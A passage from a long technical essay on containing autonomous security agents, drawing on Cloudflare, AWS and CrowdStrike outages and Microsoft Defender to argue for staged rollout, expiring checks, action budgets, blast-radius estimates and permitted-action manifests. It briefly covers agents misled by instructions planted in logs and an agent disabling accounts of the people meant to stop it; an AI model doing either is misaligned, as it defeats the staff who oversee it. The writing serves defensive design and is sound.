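| Wald's ratio reaches 19 | Advisory mode until the team has found the cause | The head of security operations and an owner of the affected systems, together |
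| The model has changed without approval, or telemetry is missing | Full suspension | Nobody |

An override should grant a fixed number of further actions and expire automatically. The enforcement point counts these actions like any others. The last row has no override because the people signing one would lack the information to judge the risk.

Tipton and Bramley advise teams to try a policy on invented scenarios before adopting it, to find unclear wording and unexpected cases. One scenario to include is an outbreak at three in the morning, when the harm points are already used up. It would show whether the analyst on duty can reach someone who can authorize more actions.

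## Two outages of 2025 caused by automated changes: Cloudflare and AWS

Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services (AWS) both had outages in late 2025 after automated systems spread or applied a faulty change. No AI agent caused either outage. At Cloudflare, engineers chose the change and a distribution system copied it to every server within seconds. At AWS, two copies of an ordinary program interfered with each other and deleted the address of a major database service. A security agent could fail in either way, since it also changes many machines and relies on facts that may be out of date by the time it acts.

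### Cloudflare on 5 December

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and its firewall blocks malicious requests. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage happened while its engineers were responding to a newly disclosed vulnerability in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection, and the engineers were raising this limit to 1 megabyte to protect as many React sites as possible.

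They were rolling out the larger size gradually when they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle it. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off. They made this second change through a different system, which sends a setting to the whole network within seconds.

The tool consisted of test rules, which the firewall ran whenever it reached a main rule marked "execute". To disable that main rule, the engineers used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly turning off misbehaving rules. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever applied the killswitch to a rule of this type. The older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, correctly skipped the rule. It then tried to record the rule's results in an object that did not exist because the rule had not run. This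 bug, which had been in the code for years, made the program fail, and the visitor got an error page.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers switch off the test tool |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts fire and Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The failure hit sites that used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Cloudflare, gives nearly the same times and describes the effects as global.

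Alerts fired three minutes after the change, but engineers took another 21 minutes to reverse it. An automatic reversal at the first alert would have ended the outage in about four minutes. Cloudflare's later post, *Code Orange* (2025), acknowledges that the company's own access controls had kept staff from the tools they needed. A security agent could cause the same problem by disabling the accounts of the people who are supposed to stop it, so the example agent may never touch the emergency accounts.

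The killswitch failure also matters for automatic suspension, because suspending an agent is itself a change to a running system. A mechanism that has interrupted ten isolations without trouble may fail the first time it interrupts the disabling of an account. Its owners need to test it on every type of action the agent can take, including half-finished actions.

Cloudflare already knew the danger of instant changes from an outage of more than two hours on 18 November. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces that outage to a change in database permissions, which produced a faulty data file for detecting bots. An automatic update then sent the file across the network. Cloudflare afterwards planned safeguards that it believes would have helped on 5 December, but it had not finished deploying them by then.

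### Staged rollout

Cloudflare already had a safer method, staged rollout, for new versions of its software. A staged rollout sends a change to a small group of machines, then to larger groups only while the machines that already have it stay healthy. At Cloudflare, the first group, or wave, is employees' traffic. Later waves cover growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans. Each team decides in advance which measurements indicate success or failure, how long to wait between waves and what to do if a check fails, so the software can reverse a bad change without waiting for a person.

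Suppose an organisation has a second security agent, which can block a program on any of the 9,400 endpoints within its scope. A staged version of one such block could work like this:

1. The software blocks the program on 94 endpoints, or 1 percent, and waits ten minutes.
2. It compares them with similar endpoints that don't have the block yet. It looks for crashes, failed logins and calls to the help desk, and it checks that all 94 are still reporting.
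3. If the results are good, it extends the block to 940 endpoints, waits another ten minutes and checks again.
4. If they are still good, it blocks the program on the remaining 8,460.

If either check fails, the software stops and removes the block from the endpoints that have it. A missing response has to count as a failure, because a crashed laptop cannot send an error report.

If the 5 December change had gone to 1 percent of servers first, and been stopped there, it would have disrupted roughly 0.28 percent of traffic for about four minutes, assuming the affected sites were spread evenly. That is about one six-hundredth of the traffic that actually failed. But errors on those servers would have had to be monitored separately, since errors in so small a share of traffic are easy to miss in a global average.

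The first wave also has to include machines on which the change would fail. Cloudflare's fault occurred only where the older proxy and the standard rules were used together, so a wave without that combination would have looked healthy. If 1 percent of endpoints have a vulnerable configuration, a random wave of 94 endpoints misses all of them 39 percent of the time (0.99^94). Picking endpoints from every department and software version would be better. *Emergency Response*, another chapter of Google's reliability book, describes a setting that made nearly all of Google's public services crash repeatedly. An earlier version had passed a thorough test on a small group, but the test did not include the rare keyword that triggered the bug. The later change got a lighter test because nobody considered it risky.

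An earlier outage at CrowdStrike, which sells security software, showed what can happen when only some kinds of change are released in stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of its sensor, the program on each protected computer, in stages, but not the data files that tell the sensor what to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of those files made the sensor look for a 21st input when it had only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024) gives Microsoft's count of 8.5 million affected devices. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the Windows sensors were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company now sends each new file to a test group and then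 to successively larger groups, waits for measurements at each step, and rolls back if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files.

After the December outage, Cloudflare froze changes to its network and promised to put settings through the same stages as software by the end of March 2026. In spring 2026, it reported that it had finished the work. A new system called Snapstone packages a change to settings, releases it gradually and reverses it if measurements get worse. Cloudflare says this process now applies "in most cases", so some changes still go out at once. It also set up backup ways for staff to get into 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April.

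Cloudflare also changed what its programs do with settings they can't read. They now keep using the last version that worked, which the company calls "fail stale", and choose between failing open and failing closed only if no such version exists. Failing stale would suit a security agent's detection rules, because yesterday's rules are mostly still right today, but it would be dangerous for the facts the agent checks before acting, as the AWS outage shows.

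### The race at AWS

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them automatically as machines are added or fail. Late on 19 October, this automation emptied DynamoDB's record for the Northern Virginia region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025).

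A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic for each of the service's names. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in different places, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Each Enactor takes the latest plan and applies it to one name after another. The sequence below follows AWS's account, but the plan numbers are invented.

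1. The first Enactor picks up plan 10. It checks once that plan 10 is newer than the last plan applied, which is plan 9, and starts work.
2. It runs into unusual delays and has to retry several names.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner writes plans 11 to 30.
4. The second Enactor picks up plan 30 and quickly applies it to every name.
5. The second Enactor starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than plan 30.
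6. At the same moment, the first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaces plan 30 with plan 10. It still relies on the check from step 1.
7. The clean-up deletes plan 10 because it is 20 generations old. Plan 10 is now the live plan, so the main name loses all its addresses.
8. The loss of the live plan leaves the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor can apply a new one.

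From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, no system could use that name to open a new connection to DynamoDB in the region. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m. The resulting failures in other services lasted until the following afternoon.

Two assumptions in the design proved false: that a check made when the first Enactor started would still hold when it finished, and that an old plan could not be in use when the clean-up ran. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* criticises AWS for not explaining why the first Enactor slowed down or why the clean-up could delete live records. An AWS engineer, Craig Howard, later gave a talk that was more informative than the written report, according to Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about system failures. According to the summary in DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an unusual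 delay in acquiring locks, which are meant to let only one Enactor write at a time, triggered a race involving all three.

Checking again just before writing would make this kind of race rarer but would not rule it out, because another Enactor could still write between the check and the write. The usual remedy is a conditional write. The Enactor requests that plan 10 be installed only if the live plan has a lower number, and the directory makes the comparison and the change as one operation. In step 6, the directory would have found plan 30 live and rejected the write. The clean-up needs a similar condition, so that it deletes a plan only if no name uses it.

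### Switching automation off, and slowing it down

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, although only one region had failed. It said it would turn them back on only after fixing the race condition and adding protections against incorrect plans. Full suspension should work this way when the fault is in the software itself, because the same fault could appear wherever the software runs. But AWS describes the automation as crucial for adding capacity and coping with hardware failures, so somebody had to handle those jobs another way in the meantime.

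A later stage of the outage is closer to what a security agent does when a faulty detector leads it to isolate healthy laptops. AWS's load balancers spread incoming traffic over many machines, and an automatic health check removes any that seem to be failing. On the morning of 20 October, new machines were entering service before their network settings had reached them. They alternately failed and passed the health check, though in some cases nothing was wrong with the machines or the load balancers. The changing results overloaded the health-check system, and its delays caused the software to take capacity out of service in whole data centre zones.

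Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers disabled the automatic removal, which brought all healthy capacity back and ended the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., shortly after the service that starts new machines recovered. During those four and a half hours, a machine that really had failed could have stayed in use, but AWS evidently judged this the smaller risk.

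AWS then announced "velocity control", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a move away from a zone, but it gave no figures. Google has published examples of similar limits from its own data centres. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a central service, in use since 2009, that approves or refuses changes to machines by other automation. One rule allows automation to retire at most 1 percent of a data centre's load balancers of a certain type in an hour. Another allows at most 5 percent of a data centre's content-delivery machines to be restarting at once. A third kind of rule, automatic braking, blocks further changes if recent ones of the same type caused damage. Perot and Schulman say the service has prevented many outages, but give no count.

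The example agent's budget has no equivalent of the 5 percent rule. A limit of 100 machines a day still lets the agent isolate 500 in five days if nobody releases any. A cap of, say, 150 machines isolated at the same time would prevent this. Once the agent reached the cap, it could isolate more only as people released some.

### When an empty list means every machine

Google's data centre automation once erased servers around the world after treating an empty list as a request for all of them. According to Google, a routine test sent two consecutive requests to shut down the same small installation. On the second request, the automation looked up the machines in the rack and got an empty list. It passed this as an empty filter to the machine database, which selected every machine in all installations of that kind for erasure. On-call staff ended the outage within an hour by disabling all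 of the team's automation and moving traffic to larger sites. Rebuilding most of the lost capacity took three days.

Cloudflare made a similar mistake on 20 February 2026. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that the company accidentally withdrew internet routes for some customers who bring their own blocks of addresses. A new clean-up task was supposed to fetch only the blocks awaiting deletion. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) reproduces the code, in which the task sent the "pending_delete" flag without a value. The server treated the empty value as no flag and returned all the blocks. Cyber Security News reports that the outage affected a quarter of these blocks, and that the task was part of the programme Cloudflare had started to prevent outages.

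Automation can also draw the wrong conclusion from something missing on a single machine. In another chapter of its book, Google describes a storage cluster that left the first disk of each machine unused to make the cluster faster. A year later, other automation assumed that a machine with an unused first disk held no data, and it wiped the whole cluster. Google had live copies of the data elsewhere. A security agent makes the same mistake if it treats a server with no recorded owner as unimportant, or a missing change calendar as proof that no maintenance is under way.

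### Four rules for security actions

These failures suggest four rules for the enforcement point.

**The enforcement point should check preconditions when the action runs.** Suppose the agent asks to isolate a laptop at 10:42, but a backlog delays the command until 11:05. In the meantime, an analyst examines the laptop, finds it healthy and closes the alert. If the enforcement point checked the alert only at 10:42, it would cut off a laptop the analyst had just cleared. To prevent this, it can give each machine's record a version number that rises whenever someone changes the record, and make the isolation command conditional on that number being the same as when the agent made the request. If the detection console doesn't accept conditional commands, the enforcement point can lock the record while it acts, as long as analysts' changes also go through the enforcement point.

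**Give every check an expiry.** Some facts go out of date sooner than others. If a fact changes at random, once every M minutes on average, the chance that it has changed t minutes after the check is 1 − e^(−t/M). To keep that chance below 1 percent, t must be no more than about a hundredth of M. The limits for the example agent could be:

| Fact | Changes on average | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Which laptop has a given network address | Every 8 hours | 5 minutes |
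| What a machine is used for | Every 2 years | 7 days |

The example agent's daily inventory is well within the second limit. The first limit matters more, because an alert may give only a network address. An agent that acts on an address it looked up an hour earlier has about a 12 percent chance of isolating someone else's laptop. Expiry can't replace a conditional action, because a fact can change a second after the check. Still, at AWS, a rule requiring the first Enactor to repeat its check every minute would probably have led it to drop plan 10.

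The agent may search with a filter, such as "all laptops running this file", but it should send the enforcement point the resulting list of machine identifiers. The enforcement point refuses a request that has no identifiers, uses a wildcard that stands for any machine, or lists far more machines than expected. If the agent asks to isolate 9,400 machines with 40 left in the hourly budget, the enforcement point should refuse the whole list and call a person rather than isolate the first 40, because a request that size is a sign that something is wrong.

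**A budget should limit speed as well as totals.** The faulty agent in the earlier example used up its hourly allowance in 48 seconds. An extra limit of 5 isolations in any 5 minutes would hold it to 15 in the 12 minutes before the security team stopped it. In a real outbreak, however, isolating 40 infected machines would take 35 minutes under that limit, so the limit can rise once an analyst has confirmed that the first five isolations were right.

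### The cost of waiting

Cloudflare's December outage is weak evidence for an objection defenders may raise to staged rollout, that it leaves most machines unprotected while the first wave is observed. The urgent protection, the larger memory limit, was going out gradually, and the change that caused the outage only switched off an unused test tool. Cloudflare now says near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

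Still, waiting has a cost, and an organisation can estimate it. Take the three-wave block above and suppose that, with no protection in place, malware infects two machines a minute. The rate falls in proportion as the block reaches more endpoints. During the first ten-minute wait, 99 percent of endpoints are unprotected, and during the second, 90 percent. Compared with blocking the program everywhere at once, the waits therefore allow about 38 more infections:

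2 × 10 × (0.99 + 0.90) = 37.8.

A faulty block that breaks computers would hit all 9,400 endpoints at once without stages, but only 94 if the first check catches it. So stages save 9,306 machines whenever a block is faulty and cost about 38 infections every time. If an infected machine does as much harm as ten broken ones, stages are worthwhile when more than about 4 percent of blocks are faulty (378 / 9,306). Shorter waits change the answer:

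| Malware speed | Wait after each of the first two waves | Extra infections | Stages are worthwhile if this share of blocks is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 machines a minute | 10 minutes | 38 | More than 4.1 percent |
| 2 machines a minute | 4 minutes | 15 | More than 1.6 percent |
| 100 machines a minute | 4 minutes | 756 | More than 81 percent |

Cloudflare's alerts fired after three minutes, so a four-minute wait could have caught that fault. A fault that appears only when people next log in would need a longer wait. The last row shows that the objection is right about fast malware, because no sensible organisation would let an agent make blocks that are faulty 81 percent of the time.

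A company can make frequent changes and still deploy each one in stages. Cloudflare started more than 50 staged deployments of one system in a single week, often with several under way at once. That count doesn't measure how long a staged change takes to reach the last machine.

Google's permission service lets staff override a limit in an emergency, for example to install an urgent security patch faster. Each override applies to a particular kind of machine or change and expires automatically. A security agent could have a similar fast path, available only when the person on call confirms that malware is spreading. Even then, the agent could test the block on five endpoints for 30 seconds before sending it everywhere. At 100 infections a minute, about 50 more machines would be infected during the test, but it would reveal whether the block immediately crashes computers.

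## Automatic containment in products and networks already in use

Some security products already isolate computers and disable accounts without human approval. Microsoft's Defender software monitors an organisation's computers, accounts, email and cloud applications, and its automatic attack disruption feature contains attacks while they are under way. According to Microsoft, the feature uses an ensemble of specialised models, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models, so it is not the kind of AI agent described earlier, in which one language model chooses each step. But it still takes security actions autonomously, and its public documentation allows a comparison with the example agent's limits.

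### What triggers a containment

Attack disruption works in three stages. Defender first combines signals from different products into one incident, for example a strange login followed by unusual commands on a server. It then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and finally contains them. Microsoft contrasts this assessment of the whole incident with blocking based on a single indicator.

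Microsoft has published a timeline from QNET, a direct-selling company where an employee opened a malicious file. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender had correlated them and chosen a response by 09:25:02, and the computer was off the network at 09:25:28. Defender spent 102 of the 128 seconds assessing the evidence, so a faster isolation command could have saved at most 26 seconds. Microsoft picked this case to promote the feature, and nobody can know what the attacker would have done with more time.

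The evidence has to meet a threshold of 99 percent, which Microsoft defines as the detectors' precision, so at least 99 in 100 cases they flag for containment should be real attacks. Microsoft first tries new detectors in audit mode, a kind of shadow mode in which software runs on live data but only records the actions it would take. It then deploys them gradually and keeps reviewing their results.

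A precision of 99 percent matches the 1 percent rate of wrong actions that the example organisation accepts, but a single customer can hardly check it. Confirming it takes 299 actions without an error, or about six years for an organisation where Defender contains 50 attacks a year. Microsoft can pool results from all its customers, though precision may be much lower than average for a customer with unusual software. Precision also depends on what Microsoft counts. If it counts incidents, a false one that disables 18 accounts is a single error.

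Microsoft also uses machine learning to help decide which detections were right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that a checker trained on the same data as the system it checks tends to have the same blind spots. Some wrong containments could therefore be counted as correct, although Microsoft's experts also classify incidents.

### The limits Microsoft documents

Defender can disable a user's account or "contain" the user, which leaves the account enabled but makes protected machines refuse its logins and file access. It can also contain a device by having the protected machines around it block all traffic to and from it. Full isolation of a device is newer and still in preview. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that it is meant for end users' workstations and lifts automatically after a defined period. Defender can take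 other actions as well, such as revoking an administrator's sessions to force the account to log in again, which it did in one intrusion that Microsoft describes.

For critical assets such as domain controllers (the servers that check logins), Defender blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* explains that these machines must keep working during an attack. Partial blocking is a useful alternative to the example agent's blanket exemption for 600 servers, which means a compromised server can go on attacking others.

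Customers can exclude user accounts, groups of devices and IP addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* recommends against this, and customers who want to turn off the feature entirely must open a support case. Microsoft says that attack disruption can act without approval even on device groups whose automation level begins with "Semi - require approval". Only the "No automated response" level exempts a group, and it also stops Defender's other automated investigations in that group.

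| Limit | What Microsoft documents for attack disruption |
|---|---|
| Targets | No cap on automatic actions; general advice to contain at most 100 devices at a time |
| Privilege | Examples of permitted actions, with milder ones for critical assets; no cap on administrator accounts |
| Scope | Exclusions by account, device group and IP address; isolation only of workstations involved in the incident |
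| Error rate | Precision of at least 99 percent; no error rate at which the feature stops itself |

So the documentation leaves out two of the example agent's four limits: the cap on targets and the error rate that triggers suspension. The advice about 100 devices appears in instructions for containing devices by hand, and the reason given is that containing more can slow down the protected machines. Microsoft may well enforce caps inside its own service. A customer can at least count the actions as they appear in Defender's Action center and page somebody when the count climbs.

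Staff undo an action from the same place. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* tells them to release the device or enable the user after they finish investigating. Other software can undo an action too early. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly makes sure all current employees have working accounts, and so re-enables a disabled account during an attack.

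### Accounts locked out by mistake

The best-documented wrong containments come from another Microsoft product, Entra ID, which manages logins. In April 2025 it wrongly flagged users' credentials as leaked and locked the users out. According to SOCRadar, a security company, Microsoft had discovered on 18 April that it was logging refresh tokens, which keep a user signed in, instead of only their metadata. When Microsoft invalidated the tokens, it set off false alerts and lockouts between 4:00 and 9:00 UTC on 20 April. Microsoft said a small percentage of users were affected.

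Administrators suspected a different cause, an app called MACE Credential Revocation that had appeared in their systems just before the lockouts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* notes that even people who log in without a password were locked out, which suggested false alarms. A precondition could have helped here. The enforcement point should block any attempt to disable an account over a leaked password if the account has no password.

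One administrator reported about half a dozen blocked accounts, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*. That is well below the example agent's cap of 20 in an hour, so a budget kept separately by each customer might never have been exceeded. Microsoft could have seen the problem more easily by counting lockouts with the same cause across all organisations. A supplier whose software acts for thousands of customers therefore needs its own budget.

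CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a second case, this one involving attack disruption itself. It comes from a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. In spring 2025, an employee typed a password into a phishing site. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The containment was right, but the security analysts didn't realise Defender had made the changes. They thought an attack was spreading and called in the organisation's security leadership. Defender labels such incidents "Attack Disruption" and shows a yellow banner, but analysts see the banner only if they open the incident.

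Enriquez then tried to provoke a harmful containment. He built a test network with 18 users and imitated an attacker working through several of their accounts. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, which locked everyone out of the domain. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should leave the feature on and exclude particular users or devices where necessary.

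The test was small, and if an attacker really controls 18 accounts, there is good reason to disable many of them. But the example agent's cap of 20 accounts an hour would not have prevented the lockout either, because the network had only 18. A cap should also limit the share of accounts disabled, say to 5 percent of the total. The rule protecting the emergency accounts is what prevents a full lockout. But an account that no automation may disable is especially attractive to an intruder, so the organisation should keep its credentials offline and page someone whenever anybody uses it.

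### Calculating the blast radius before a repair

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that estimates the effect of each action before taking it, rather than counting targets, which treats every machine as equal. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, and the system repairs routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls at a major cloud provider. One AI agent classifies the incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth verifies the result.

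Before any repair, the software makes three checks. It uses the network's topology to identify which services and customers would be affected if the repair went wrong, verifies that the remaining equipment has enough spare capacity to do without the device temporarily, and looks for other work in progress that could add to the damage. If the estimated blast radius exceeds a configurable threshold, the software blocks the repair and calls a person.

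Suppose, with invented figures, that a site has four routers, each able to carry 100 gigabits per second, and its traffic is 240 gigabits per second. The agent tries to restart one router. The other three can carry 300, so the software allows the restart. If an engineer has already taken another router out of service, the remaining two can carry only 200, so the software blocks it. A limit based only on the number of devices restarted would have allowed the restart in both cases.

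A security agent also needs to calculate how many machines an action will affect. Microsoft warns that isolating a server running Hyper-V, its software for hosting virtual machines, also cuts off every virtual machine on it. If the server hosts 30, a budget that counts machines should count that isolation as 31.

The blast-radius check can be wrong, so Malik's system also prepares to reverse each repair:

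1. It saves the device's configuration.
2. It makes the change, checking intermediate results along the way.
3. It runs health checks suited to the type of incident and watches for problems during a set period afterwards.
4. If a check fails or the measurements get worse than a set limit, it restores the saved configuration without waiting for a person.

If the agent fails too often at one category of incident, it drops to a lower level of autonomy for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to advisory mode. Separating categories would also suit a security agent, since poor judgement about disabling accounts is no reason to stop it from isolating laptops.

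Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90 percent of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It made unnecessary repairs in under 5 percent of cases, and none of these affected customers. No repair exceeded its predicted blast radius, and every rollback finished in time. These are the operator's own results, and the paper gives neither the number of incidents nor the value of any threshold. The claims of zero failures are hard to assess without the number of incidents, because no failures in 300 repairs would be compatible with a true failure rate of 1 percent, while none in 30,000 would put the rate below about 0.01 percent.

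### Repair and defence

A 5 percent rate of unnecessary repairs may be acceptable in a network with spare routers, because traffic takes another path while a router restarts. Employees don't have spare laptops to switch to, and the same rate in a security agent would be five times the example organisation's limit.

A broken router also doesn't react to being repaired, whereas an attacker who loses one account may try another. Microsoft describes an incident in which Defender had to contain additional compromised accounts. A repair agent can learn from past incidents because cables and memory chips keep failing in much the same ways, but in security, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out, an opponent looks for the defence's mistakes to use them again.

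Spare capacity is also a weaker safeguard during an attack. Two servers that can stand in for each other usually run the same software, so an intruder who has broken into one can probably break into the other. Isolating the first may then move all the work to a second compromised machine.

But automatic rollback changes the most between network repair and defence. Restoring the earlier configuration is nearly always safe in network repair, but in defence it returns the system to the state in which the attacker had access. Poor health measurements would also trigger a rollback too easily, because an isolated server stops answering requests and looks broken to any monitor. An intruder could even cause errors elsewhere to get the isolation reversed. The security agent's trigger should instead be evidence that the containment was a mistake, such as an analyst's verdict or a withdrawn detection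 rule.

The same problem affects Defender's time limit on isolation. The limit protects an employee whose laptop nobody remembers to release, but if the malware is still on the machine when the time runs out, the attacker gets the connection back. A safer version would check the alert shortly before the deadline and, if it was still open, extend the isolation and call an analyst.

### The case for acting without approval

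Attackers often choose hours when nobody is watching. Microsoft describes an attack on a medical research lab in August 2023 whose first signs appeared at about four on a Friday morning. Defender contained the compromised account before it did any harm. If containment had required human approval, the outcome would have depended on how quickly someone responded at that hour.

Human approval can be fast, though, when an analyst is already at the screen. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system that contains nothing until a person clicks to approve, and reports a median of 6.3 seconds from detection to approval. Defender's isolation at QNET took 128 seconds, although the two systems are very different. But six seconds is hardly enough to examine the evidence, and an organisation has to pay for night shifts if it wants an analyst available at all hours.

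With an action envelope, a person decides in advance which actions the agent may take on its own. The examples in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* include slowing down a burst of login attempts with stolen passwords and quarantining a machine that is sending out data. Somebody audits these actions afterwards. All other actions wait for approval, and the agent can't take them even when they are too urgent to wait. For example, it may not shut down a payment server overnight without approval, even though that might occasionally be the right thing to do.

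This argument depends on someone having actually made the decision. Microsoft recommends leaving attack disruption on by default, so a customer who has never opened the settings is using limits that the supplier chose. Those limits may be good, but nobody at that organisation has considered whether it can do without its domain administrator for a morning.

Automatic containment can also come too late, even at machine speed. In the intrusion where Defender revoked an administrator's sessions, Microsoft concedes that the first malicious action by an abused account had already exposed all the credentials in the organisation's directory. Stopping that account could no longer prevent the compromise of the whole domain.

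### Which actions can be undone

The envelope may contain only reversible actions, but suppliers use that word loosely, and reversing an action often restores access without repairing the consequences.

| Action | What reversal restores | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | The network connection | Lost working time, interrupted transfers |
| Disable an account | Logins, with files and email intact | Scheduled jobs that failed in the meantime |
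| Revoke sessions | Nothing; the user logs in again | Work that was open in those sessions |
| Force a password reset | Nothing; the old password stays invalid | Devices and scripts that still use the old one |

The last two actions can't be undone, but they usually take up only a few minutes of a user's time. The person who sets the envelope therefore has to consider harm as well as reversibility. A block that looks reversible can also lead to a permanent change, as happened in one of the mistaken Entra lockouts. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes how its writer was locked out and found that changing the password was the easiest way back in.

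Releasing an isolated computer can fail. Microsoft warns that machines that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from isolation. A machine that sends all its traffic through a virtual private network can't reach Defender's cloud service once isolated, so a release command may never arrive. A script can force the release of an unresponsive Windows machine, but somebody has to get it onto a computer that has no network connection. An organisation that has never rehearsed releasing machines doesn't know how long a rollback takes.

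Isolation can also take effect late. If a computer is off when Defender sends the command, Defender keeps trying for up to three days. An employee returning from a long weekend may lose network access because of an alert that an analyst closed on Friday. The change budget therefore has to count an unconfirmed isolation for three days, and closing an alert should cancel any pending command.

### Ten minutes without a server

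Isolating a laptop for ten minutes costs about ten minutes of one person's work. Servers are harder to price, because other people and machines are waiting for them. Take an invented order server that receives 30 orders a minute and can process 40. After ten minutes of isolation, 300 orders are waiting. Once it is back, the server handles 10 more a minute than arrive, so it needs another 30 minutes to catch up:

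recovery time = isolation time × arrival rate / (capacity − arrival rate) = 10 × 30 / (40 − 30) = 30 minutes.

At a busier time, with 38 orders a minute, recovering from the same isolation takes 190 minutes. The disruption continues even after the action is reversed at ten minutes, so the spare-capacity check in Malik's system matters for containment too.

If 30 percent of the 300 waiting customers give up and each order would have earned $40, the company loses $3,600. A login server outage can do more harm. If 2,000 employees can't log in for ten minutes, they lose a total of 333 hours of work.

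The alternative is to wait ten minutes for a person to decide. Let p be the probability that the machine is compromised, L the harm that isolating it ten minutes earlier would prevent, and C the cost of isolating a healthy machine until the person releases it. A compromised machine has to come off the network in either case, so its downtime doesn't affect the choice. Acting at once is better when

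p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

Suppose the early isolation would prevent $5,000 of harm. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $10, the agent should isolate it when the probability of compromise is above 0.2 percent. For the order server, where a wrong isolation costs $3,600, the threshold is 42 percent. At the 99 percent Microsoft requires, isolating at once is worthwhile unless a wrong isolation costs more than 99 times the harm a correct one would prevent.

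For a single machine, this is a strong argument for letting software act, and it suggests that Defender's threshold is stricter than necessary for laptops. But the formula treats each machine separately. At a threshold of 0.2 percent, the agent would isolate hundreds of healthy laptops for each compromised one, which no employer would tolerate for long. A faulty detection rule can also make the same mistake on every machine at once, and an attacker who copies Enriquez's method can make a harmful containment appear to warrant 99 percent confidence. A high threshold keeps ordinary mistakes rare, but a cap is still useful because it limits the damage when many happen at once.

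### A manifest of permitted actions

Software must also be able to check the envelope. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a design in which each security agent has a manifest, a file listing the only actions it may request. The language model can read a limited amount of telemetry but cannot run anything. It fills in a report with fixed fields, and ordinary code rejects the report if it is malformed or if the requested action isn't in the manifest.

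Barbieri and colleagues tested two agents on a small simulated network, against an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. The manifests allowed a single action, blocking a network address. In 13 of 18 trials, the agent's report passed the checks and the block contained the attack. In four, the code rejected the report because of its format and, since it fails closed, prevented a response. In the remaining trial, the agent decided not to act. They didn't measure how often the agents would block harmless traffic.

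They argue that the manifest also limits what an attacker can achieve by planting instructions in the logs an agent reads. It does restrict the kinds of action available, but a misled agent could still ask to block the login server's address, because the manifest allows blocking addresses. A further check, which the prototype applies only after a run, requires the target to appear in the telemetry the agent has seen. A login server would often pass this check, because nearly every machine on a network contacts one. The manifest therefore needs a list of protected targets and a cap on the number of blocks alongside it.

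## An experiment with response budgets in a simulated network

A manifest or an enforcement point limits an agent from outside but doesn't teach it to manage with fewer actions. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (June 2026), Silva trained defenders to keep within three budgets and also blocked them once a budget ran out. The defenders were small neural networks in a simulator, not language models, but the formulas are public, and Silva counted how often each kind of defender went over its limit.

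### The network and the three budgets

CAGE Challenge 4 is a competition for automated defenders, and researchers still use its simulator to compare them. The simulator models a company network with nine subnets. A scripted attacker starts on a contractor's subnet and tries to reach two operational zones that the company's missions depend on. Five agents defend the network in each 500-step episode. Four of them watch one subnet each, and the fifth watches three.

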